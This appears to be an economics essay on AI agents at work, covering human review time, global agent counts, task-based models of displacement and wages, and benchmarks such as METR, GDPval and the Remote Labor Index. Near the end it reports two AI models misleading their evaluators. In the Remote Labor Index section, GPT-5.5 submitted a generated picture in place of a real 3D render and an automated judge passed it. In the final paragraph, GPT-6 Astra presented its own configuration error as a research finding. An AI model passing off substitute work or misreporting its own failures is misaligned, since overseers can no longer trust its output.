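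OpenAI's staff can use agents without limit, so their usage is a rough check on the four running agents in the example. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026, and Tunguz describes a top researcher there as running four agents in parallel. Both figures are close to four, though I chose the times in the example only to make the arithmetic easy.

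### Reviewing less of the work

At Anthropic, where agents spend much of their time waiting for people, some employees could not read everything their agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the company's estimates of how long it would take to read one week's output at 250 words a minute. Marketing staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, finance staff 43, and engineers and researchers 424, which is more than ten 40-hour weeks. Much of this text is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but engineers and researchers still have to trust most of it or check it another way.

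Letting agents run for longer can free up workers' attention. If neglect time rises from 20 minutes to two hours and interaction time stays at five minutes, fan-out rises from five to 25. But a longer run usually leaves more to check, and if interaction time also rises sixfold, to 30 minutes, fan-out stays at five. A mistake made at a random point also goes unnoticed for longer, an average of an hour in a two-hour run compared with ten minutes in a 20-minute run, and the agent may build on it in the meantime. Tunguz reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

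A firm can also have a second agent check the first, or have a person check only a sample. Suppose one piece of work in ten contains a serious error, and a person who reads it always finds the error. Of the five minutes the person spends on each piece, one goes on instructions and four on review. If the checking agent catches eight errors in ten and wrongly flags one sound piece in 20, a person who reads only the flagged pieces reads 12.5 in every 100.

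| Method | Person's time per piece | Fan-out | Pieces per hour | Missed errors per 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person reads everything | 5 min | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Person reads what a checking agent flags | 1.5 min | 14 | 40 | 32 |
| Person reads a random fifth | 1.8 min | 12 | 33 | 107 |

Compared with full review, the checking agent allows 35 more pieces of work for each error missed, and sampling allows eight. Leaving aside running costs, a firm gains from the checking agent only if a missed error does less damage than 35 pieces of work are worth. That may well be true of internal summaries, but probably not of tax returns. If the checking agent uses the same model as the agent it checks, it may make the same mistakes. If it catches only half the errors, the number missed rises from 32 a week to 87. Sampling has the advantage of giving the firm an unbiased estimate of how often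 its agents make errors.

Less review also raises the bill, because each person can keep more agents running. Under full review, four agents cost $54 an hour at $13.40 each. With the checking agent, one person can run about 13, which cost $179 an hour before the checker's own tokens. That is more than twice the engineer's pay. Uber's $1,500 cap on one tool would not cover four agents throughout the month even at $3.25 an hour. For employees with a cap like that, the budget limits the number of agents before attention does, while at OpenAI attention is the tighter limit.

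### How many agents the world is running

OpenRouter's records allow a rough estimate of how many agents are running worldwide. The service recorded 371 trillion agentic tokens in the first 27 days of September 2026, which at that rate comes to about 412 trillion for the full month. Borri and colleagues put OpenRouter's share of global use at 2%, and dividing by that share gives about 20.6 quadrillion agentic tokens a month worldwide.

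The number of full-time agents depends on how many tokens each one uses. Migdal's main agent used 18.5 million an hour. The average Claude Code user, who spends $3.25 an hour, would use about 2.2 million at the same price of $1.50 per million tokens. A middle value of 6.25 million an hour comes to 1 billion tokens in a 160-hour month. Dividing the total by that gives about 20 million full-time agents.

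| Assumption changed | Full-time agents |
|---|---|
| None | 21 million |
| OpenRouter's share is 1% | 41 million |
| OpenRouter's share is 4% | 10 million |
| An agent uses 2.2 million tokens an hour | 59 million |
| An agent uses 18.5 million tokens an hour | 7 million |
| Agents account for 30% of tokens worldwide, against 77% on OpenRouter | 8 million |
| "Full-time" means 24 hours a day | 5 million |

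Combining the assumptions that lower the estimate, apart from round-the-clock running, gives 1.4 million agents, while combining those that raise it gives 117 million, more than 80 times as many. The number of tokens per agent hour affects the estimate most. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* describes a closely related quantity, the tokens needed per unit of useful work, as poorly measured. Even the highest estimate is about one agent for every 30 of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers.

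These figures count agents in use, and the available hardware could perhaps run more. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI alone could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It combined two methods, both starting from about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing by the 240,000 tokens that a person might "process" in a working day of thought gives 80 million workers. Dividing by the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 would need for eight hours' worth of human software work gives 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI's estimate measures human-equivalent work, whereas the OpenRouter estimate measures running time, and an agent can run all day without doing a day's work. The heaviest user on Meta's dashboard used 280 billion tokens in 30 days, which would count as 280 full-time agents.

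OpenRouter's users also differ from other AI users. They pay for each token and can switch between models, and many are developers. According to Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics*, they have moved easy and medium-difficulty work to much cheaper open models, especially Chinese ones. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) found that in April, Anthropic had 12.3% of the tokens among OpenRouter's leading suppliers but 46.3% of the spending. People who pay less per token have less reason to economise, so a token on OpenRouter may represent less work than one a large company buys directly from Anthropic.

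OpenRouter leaves out people who use agents through a subscription and the staff of AI companies. Agents also probably make up more of its use than they do in the rest of the market, where many people only chat. The 2% share covers Borri and colleagues' whole dataset, not just September. If global use grew more slowly than OpenRouter's traffic over the preceding year, OpenRouter's share in September was above 2% and the world was running fewer than 20 million agents.

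## Economic models of replacing workers with agents

Cheap agent hours give firms a reason to hand work over to agents, but the low cost alone does not determine how many people those firms will employ afterwards. Economists have several models of the effect on employment, and modest changes in the assumptions can turn predicted job losses into job gains.

### Displacement, lower prices and new tasks

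Many of these models build on the task model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever can do it more cheaply.

When agents take over tasks, the people who used to do them lose that work, which is called the displacement effect. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction, because lower costs lead to lower prices and higher sales, which raises demand for people in the remaining tasks. Lower prices also leave customers with more money to spend elsewhere. Over a longer period, people move into new tasks, such as the meta-work that Anthropic's employees have taken on. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that automation encourages this move by depressing wages, which makes it more profitable to find new uses for people.

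### When cheaper work means more jobs

Suppose a firm sells bookkeeping, its only cost is labour, and each unit of the service costs 1. Agents take over 60% of the labour at a tenth of the cost. Each unit then needs 0.4 of the human labour it used to, and its cost is

0.4 + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.46.

If the price falls in line with cost, the effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand (ε), which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity, sales rise to 0.46^(−ε) times their old level, so bookkeeping employment becomes 0.4 × 0.46^(−ε) times its old level. Employment stays the same when ε = ln 0.4 / ln 0.46, or about 1.18, and rises when ε is higher.

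| Elasticity of demand | Sales (before = 1) | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −60% |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | −41% |
| 1 | 2.17 | −13% |
| 1.18 | 2.50 | 0% |
| 2 | 4.73 | +89% |

The elasticity of demand probably varies a lot between office services. A company that has to file one set of accounts a year will not file more when accounting gets cheaper, but it may have many software projects that are not worth paying for at today's prices.

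At an elasticity of 0.5, 41 of every 100 bookkeepers lose their jobs, but customers also spend 32% less on bookkeeping. If customers spent all the savings on other services whose only cost is labour at the same wage, they would pay for 32 jobs. The money that paid the other nine bookkeepers is now spent on agents, and part of it pays people who build and run data centres. So in the best case, most of the lost jobs are replaced elsewhere in the economy, but the bookkeepers may not be able to do the new jobs or may live in the wrong place.

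The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Price | Human labour per unit | Break-even elasticity | Jobs at an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.40 | 1.18 | −41% |
| Agents cost half as much as people | 0.70 | 0.40 | 2.57 | −52% |
| Agents cost almost nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | −37% |
| Checking takes a quarter of the time saved | 0.61 | 0.55 | 1.21 | −30% |
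| The firm passes on half the saving | 0.73 | 0.40 | 2.91 | −53% |
| Wages fall by 20% | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.95 | −35% |

If labour is only half of a firm's total costs, its price also falls only to 0.73, so the result is the same as for a firm that passes on half the saving. Wage cuts save some jobs, but the workers who keep their jobs earn less.

Agents that are only slightly cheaper than people reduce employment the most, because they displace as much labour as far cheaper agents would but barely lower the firm's prices. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) show that if machines improve gradually, a firm switches a task to a machine once it costs the same as a person, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises later, as the machine keeps improving faster than a person would. This suggests that some job losses from agents could come before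 the lower prices that would offset them.

The example also treats the whole industry as one firm. A single firm that adopts agents early can win customers from its rivals, so demand for its services is more elastic than demand for the industry's. It may hire while bookkeeping as a whole loses jobs, so the growth of individual firms that use agents is a poor guide to total employment.

### Bottleneck tasks

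The bookkeeping example assumes that every unit of the service needs the same mix of tasks. In reality a firm can sometimes make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. Economists measure how easily with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is 0 if the mix is fixed. If agents speed up 60% of a person's work by a factor of *a*, and the person spends the time saved wherever it is most useful, output rises to

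(0.4 + 0.6 × a^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

times its old level.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if agents are 10 times faster | Output if agents are infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.9 times | 6.3 times |
| 1 | 4.0 times | No limit |

When the elasticity is below one, the tasks that agents do not speed up limit how far output can rise, however good the agents become at everything else. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls these bottlenecks "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

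Jones and Christopher Tonetti put this into a model of the whole US economy. They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used) between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. In their projection based on the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

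These numbers are preliminary and depend on a measurement the two economists call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks industries had automated and when. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, objects that even their fastest scenario is too slow. That scenario has growth of 13% by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner. This objection is hard to dismiss because the fast scenario bases its pace on the history of one industry, and the model allows agents to go faster. Weak links would still delay the gains, but for less time.

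A bottleneck can also be good for the person who works at it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task, so one bad task spoils the whole. The idea comes from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, named after the O-ring, the seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (Imas) gives the example of a drummer who is only mostly on the beat.

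Suppose an analyst spends ten hours on a report, two on each of five tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time the analyst spends on it, and the quality of the report is the product of the five. If an agent takes over one task, the analyst can spend two and a half hours on each of the other four, making each 25% better. The report is then 1.25⁴ = 2.44 times as good if the agent does its task as well as the analyst did, and still 22% better if the agent does it half as well. Handing over this first task improves the report as long as the agent's work is more than 41% as good as the analyst's was. After agents have taken three tasks, the analyst spends five hours on each of the remaining two. Handing over one of those improves the report only if the agent does it more than 25% better than the analyst did in two hours.

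The jump in quality is exaggerated, since few tasks keep improving in proportion to the time spent on them. But it shows why Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise a worker's income, and why they think exposure measures overstate displacement. Such measures add up the tasks agents can do but leave out the increased value of the remaining tasks, which goes to whoever performs them. If senior staff decide what to analyse and answer to the client, their time becomes more valuable, while a junior worker whose tasks can all be done by agents has nothing left to concentrate on. Pay can also rise for those who stay while the number of jobs falls, because a firm whose analysts each produce more will need fewer of them unless demand rises enough.

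### Chains of adjacent steps

The order of tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If an AI system only drafts the report, the data scientist has to check the draft. If it finds the data, builds the analysis and drafts the report in one go, the data scientist still checks only the report. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps a chain, and they assume that the final check takes the same amount of work however many steps the chain has.

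Suppose checking a report takes 30 minutes, the AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and it starts again whenever the check finds a failure. If the AI only drafts the report, checking takes an average of 30/0.9 = 33 minutes. If it does both the analysis and the drafting, with one check at the end, checking takes 30/0.9² = 37 minutes. Now suppose the data scientist could do the analysis by hand in 20 minutes. Automating the analysis as a separate step with its own 30-minute check would take 33 minutes of human time, so doing it by hand would be faster. But adding it to the chain takes only four more minutes of checking, so the firm automates it even though a person is better at that step on its own.

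At a success rate of 60%, adding the analysis to the chain would take 33 extra minutes, so the data scientist would still do it. The AI takes over the analysis at about 69%. Raising the success rate from 50% to 65% therefore doesn't change who does which step, but raising it from 65% to 70% moves a whole step to the AI. In a long workflow, several steps may move at once.

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do with Anthropic's data on what its users do with it. They took the order of the steps from a business-process catalogue compiled by practitioners and, for a wider range of occupations, from a language model. The steps that AI does are next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. When similar steps appear in different workflows, AI is more likely to do the ones whose neighbouring steps it also does. AI also does less of the work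 where the steps it could do are scattered. These results support the theory but do not show that its proposed mechanism is the cause, because neighbouring steps may also resemble each other in ways that the ratings miss.

The theory doesn't predict which level of seniority agents will favour. A firm might hire a single, less skilled person to check a long chain, which would favour junior staff. This works only if that person can tell a good result from a bad one, and the error in a report may lie in an analysis that nobody has looked at. Demirer and colleagues also find that better AI can make jobs broader or narrower. Chains remove skilled work from a job, so one person can cover more of the process, but they also make it easier to hand work from one person to another, which allows narrower jobs.

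### Firms as hierarchies of knowledge

Ide and Talamàs address seniority directly, starting from a model that Luis Garicano introduced in 2000, in which problems vary in difficulty and people vary in knowledge. Less knowledgeable people handle routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable "solvers", who spend their time on them. Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge and run on computing power so plentiful that human time is the scarce resource.

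If agents know about as much as routine workers, the best solvers stop helping junior colleagues and support agents instead. The least knowledgeable people lose because they compete with agents for routine work and get help from weaker solvers. The most knowledgeable people gain, and some of the better routine workers become solvers.

The result changes if agents know as much as solvers. The least knowledgeable people gain because they can get expert help cheaply, and the most knowledgeable gain because they can use agents for routine work. The weakest solvers have to return to routine work. If AI can only give advice, as a chatbot mostly does, the least knowledgeable gain the most because it does not compete with them for routine work. A rule that kept AI in an advisory role would therefore reduce inequality but also lower total output.

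This could explain why experiments with chatbots, which advise workers, have often found the largest benefits for the least skilled. It could also explain the evidence Anthropic (2026) cites in its economic policy framework of weaker employment growth for entry-level workers in exposed occupations, since agents do routine work. But the assumption of plentiful computing power does not fit firms that cap what each employee may spend on AI. Treating knowledge as a single scale is another weakness, since an agent may know more tax law than a partner and still miss something an office junior would notice.

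*The Turing Valley* (2024) assumes that people and machines have different kinds of knowledge. When a machine tries each problem first, a person's pay depends on their chance of solving the problems it fails to solve. An accountant who knows a client's business well may do better on those problems than on problems in general. A junior accountant with mostly textbook knowledge would probably do worse on them, because the agent has already solved the textbook problems. By this reasoning, experience protects workers only if it teaches them something that agents don't know.

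### Wages if agents can do nearly everything

In all of these models, people still have some work to do. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models what happens to wages as that work shrinks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the work people do. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that simpler tasks are automated first. Wages rise at first because the economy becomes more productive, then fall as displacement outweighs that gain. Automation also leads people to invest in more capital, which raises wages, so the outcome depends on whether automation or capital grows faster.

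If the complexity of tasks has a limit, automation eventually reaches it and wages collapse, however much people save. If complexity has no limit, wages rise forever provided that enough very complex tasks always remain; otherwise they still collapse in the end. The result therefore depends on how much human work lies far beyond what machines can do now, which nobody has a good way to measure. A shortage of a resource such as minerals makes the outlook worse, because it can stop growth as well as bring down wages.

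Restrepo (2025), who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes in *We Won't be Missed* that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and advancing science, is essential for further growth. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows. In his model, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. People may still do some of it alongside computers, and may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

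Once that has happened, output is proportional to computing power plus human labour, with labour measured by the computing power it saves:

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace human work).

A is the output from one unit of computing power. The formula leaves out supplementary work that only people do, which adds a limited amount. A worker earns at most A times the computing power needed to replace them. If an hour of an accountant's work could be done with computing power that would otherwise produce $20 of output, the accountant earns $20 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Total wages stop growing while output keeps growing, so labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

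It could take a long time for the world's computers to match the computing power of all its workers' brains. Restrepo cites figures of about 10²¹ operations a second for the world's computers and between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ for a human brain. By those figures, the brains of 3.5 billion workers have at least 35,000 times the computing power of all existing computers. Computing power would have to double about 15 times to match them, or 22 times using the higher figure for the brain. The amount needed to replace workers could be far lower, though, because software may be able to do a person's job with much less computing power than a brain uses.

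Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group end up earning at least as much as they did before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. If they earned less than that in the new economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. The argument requires people and computing power to be the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to compete for them with an economy that can pay much more, and wages alone may fall. Restrepo replies that combined income from wages and land would still rise, but workers who own no land would not receive the land income.

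The guarantee covers total wages, so individual groups can still lose. In Restrepo's model, if the computing power needed to replace each kind of work falls by the same factor, wages stay the same, because each unit of computing power becomes more valuable by that factor. A group loses when the computing power needed to replace its work falls more than it does for other work. Office workers are particularly at risk if agents learn to do accounts long before robots can repair a roof.

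How quickly wages change depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile, and wages move gradually. If computing power is plentiful and software is the obstacle, firms automate a task as soon as software can do it, and wages can fall suddenly. Workers whose last remaining task is automated this way always take a pay cut, because until then only they could do something everyone needed.

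In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), automation becomes very slow in the long run, and output grows explosively while wages stagnate, a result between wage collapse and wage growth. In all three models, wages can stop rising with output. The level at which this happens differs, mainly because the models use different assumptions about the tasks that are hardest to automate.

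### What agents could add to national output

To estimate the effect of AI on a whole economy, economists often use a rule known as Hulten's theorem. For small improvements,

gain in output = share of the economy affected × average cost saving.

If AI makes 10% of the economy 20% cheaper to run, output rises by about 2%. Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

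In 2024 Acemoglu used this approach to estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points. Both estimates predate the agents that firms now use. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, from November 2025, put the gain in labour productivity (output per hour worked) at 1.8 points a year, equivalent to about 1.1 points of TFP.

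*AI Economics* (2026) finds that the two estimates differ mostly in how much time AI saves. Acemoglu took his figures from experiments in 2022 and 2023, in which a one-hour task took about 45 minutes with AI. He also counted only the tasks that would be cost-effective to automate. According to *AI Economics*, about 18.5% of wages go to tasks that AI could affect. A 25% time saving on those tasks would raise labour productivity by 4.6% over ten years, or TFP by about 0.28 points a year. Acemoglu's estimate is less than 0.1 points a year, so he must have excluded nearly two thirds of the tasks or more because automating them would not be cost-effective.

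Anthropic had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long a professional would have needed for each task without AI. The average estimated time saving was 80%, a fivefold speedup. Anthropic applied no cost filter, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. It also used the logarithm of the speedup, which counts a fivefold improvement as ln 5 = 1.61 instead of 0.8. At that value, a gain of 1.8 points a year for ten years requires only about 11% of wages to be affected. *AI Economics* gives a share of 18% to 20% for Anthropic too, but this would produce a gain of about 3 points a year, so that share is probably too high.

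Using the logarithm doubles the result. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, at which bottlenecks do not set an upper limit. In January, Anthropic (2026) tested this assumption by repeating the calculation with an elasticity of 0.5. It also reduced the time savings to account for tasks at which Claude fails.

| Estimate | Measure | Points added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | TFP | Less than 0.1 |
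| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | TFP | 0.7 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Labour productivity | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, allowing for failures | Labour productivity | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic, allowing for bottlenecks | Labour productivity | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Anthropic, allowing for both | Labour productivity | 0.6 to 0.8 |

Anthropic sells the product it is assessing, and the time savings it estimates are larger than those found in most experiments. Claude's estimates leave out the time users spent checking and correcting its work after a conversation ended. People also choose to use Claude for tasks it does well, and the calculation applies the savings on those to every instance of the same task. On 1,000 software tasks, Claude's estimates of task length were only slightly less accurate than the developers' own, with a rank correlation with recorded times of 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers.

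Other assumptions make the estimates too low. The estimates assume that AI stays at its late-2025 level for ten years, and they leave out faster scientific progress. They also come from a period when most users were chatting with Claude or sending it single requests, before agents accounted for much of the traffic. An up-to-date estimate would have to include the time agents save, minus the time spent checking their work, and would probably be higher.

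US labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1947 and 1.8% since 2019, according to official figures cited by Anthropic. An extra percentage point would raise the recent rate to 2.8%, about the rate of the late 1990s, and after ten years each hour of work would produce 10% more than it otherwise would have. The increase Acemoglu estimates would be too small to notice. The average since 2019 does not show which estimate is right, because most of that period came before agents were widely used.

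Even good agents may take years to show up in productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed in 2021 that measured productivity follows a J-curve after a major new technology arrives, dipping before it rises. Suppose a firm of 100 people has ten of them spend a year reorganising its work around agents. Official statistics count their hours but not the value of the new way of working, so output per hour appears to fall by 10%. When the reorganisation pays off, output rises without any recorded investment, and productivity looks better than it is. Demirer and colleagues also expect a delay, but because better AI changes little until it is reliable enough for long chains of tasks. Jones's argument about weak links also implies a late payoff, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts his case for modest growth effects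 even if AI continues to improve rapidly.

An argument that gains will arrive late is hard to refute, because weak figures today are consistent with both delayed gains and AI that does little. But the J-curve gives a reason to expect a later surge only if firms are paying to reorganise now, rather than giving staff agents and leaving everything else as it was.

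## Tests of agents on professional tasks

The number of jobs at risk in these models depends on which tasks agents can do and how often they fail. Researchers test both by giving agents the kind of work people are paid to do and comparing the results with those of professionals.

### Software tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, and defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon indicates the difficulty of the work rather than the agent's running time, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

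METR's human baseline comes from specialists it hires in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the specialists' times on successful attempts. METR runs each agent on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

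METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a horizon of 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had reached about 12 hours. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

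The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but many of those lengths are estimates because nobody timed a person doing the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that none of the roughly 230 tasks is longer than 30 hours. An agent that passes nearly all of them could have a horizon of two days or two weeks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

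Most employers need more than 50% success. Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon, meaning it succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. It would then succeed at 80% of 3-hour tasks.

| Success rate required | Odds of success | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
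| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7 minutes |

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

The same proportional increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

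In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that capabilities are still growing exponentially in some areas, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and a program can't easily check judgment.

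Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the 80%-success time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios could be far off because they rely on extrapolation. But METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

The people who maintain a software project may reject code that passes automatic tests, for example because it duplicates existing code. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

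### Office documents and professional services

OpenAI's test GDPval covers a much wider range of work. Brand and Burnham (2026) explain in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that OpenAI began with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to use a price spreadsheet to prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards.

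Experts compare the agent's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%. A report slightly less clear than the professional's counts the same as one that would lose the client, so the results don't show how bad the losses were.

More than half of the tasks involve research on the live web, which can make them easier than the original work. About 5% are set at a date that has now passed, so an agent can look up what happened. One of these requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025.

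Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing occupations by their share of GDP, because many tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, including finance, law and chip design. That selection suits a firm deciding whether to buy an expensive model, but GDPval's broader one is more useful for judging the effect on employment.

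Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train AI, built APEX-Agents around three highly paid jobs: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. Its 480 tasks take an expert about two hours each. In one task, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. The folder it receives also contains files on an unrelated client and on privacy laws from outside Europe. An AI model grades the answers against a checklist of facts.

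Opus 4.6 had the best score in February, at 30%. Brand and Burnham suspect that Mercor's software lowered the models' scores. It gives them 79 tools, many of which are unfamiliar versions of ordinary programming tools. A coding agent such as Claude Code would probably do better.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the Center for AI Safety and the AI company Scale AI, uses projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects took 29 hours on average, but Scale AI puts the median at about 11.5 hours and $200. Most involve images, video, sound or 3D models, because evaluators must be able to judge the results by looking or listening.

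Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would find its work at least as good. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, almost twice the rate of Opus 4.8. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates the result to July and gives the rate as 16.1%.

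Part of this increase came from better testing conditions. The first agents had an hour for each project and lacked much of the software they needed. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers had lengthened the time limit and installed more software, so better models probably account for much of the increase.

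The center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If it had always spent the full amount, each success would have cost about $950, while the original clients paid an average of about $600. The actual cost was lower because many projects stayed under the limit. But a client would also have to review about six projects to find one worth accepting.

The center tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent. It adjusted this automated judge until its verdicts on older models matched people's, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In a project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a proper render of its crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the substitution, which is something agents do badly. Firms that have one agent check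 another run a similar risk, because a new model may get better at producing convincing work faster than the checker gets better at inspecting it.

### Research and analysis

Economic research is closer to ordinary office work than jewellery design is. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks AI is already very good at it. In October 2026 he launched Econvitals, a website he built in his spare time with Claude and a little help from research assistants. Irwin (2026) reports in *AI economic research is getting really good* that the site rates speeches by Federal Reserve officials on how strongly they favour higher or lower interest rates, and emails notes on new data. Work on this scale used to take thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget.

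Furman had OpenAI's Codex cross-check some of Claude's work. He says that AI with fact-checking agents is "completely reliable" on facts. This seems too strong. The agent that updated Andrew Hall's paper on voting by mail missed some data and miscoded some of the rest, though a separate fact-checker might have caught those errors. Good research also requires more than correct facts. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that another of Furman's systems, Paperwright, wrote a 65-page paper in about six hours from a short prompt, and that Furman judged the paper below the standard of a mid-level journal.

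Epoch AI tested agents on its own work, which includes planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A fact-checking agent could miss this mistake because the 22% figure was correct.

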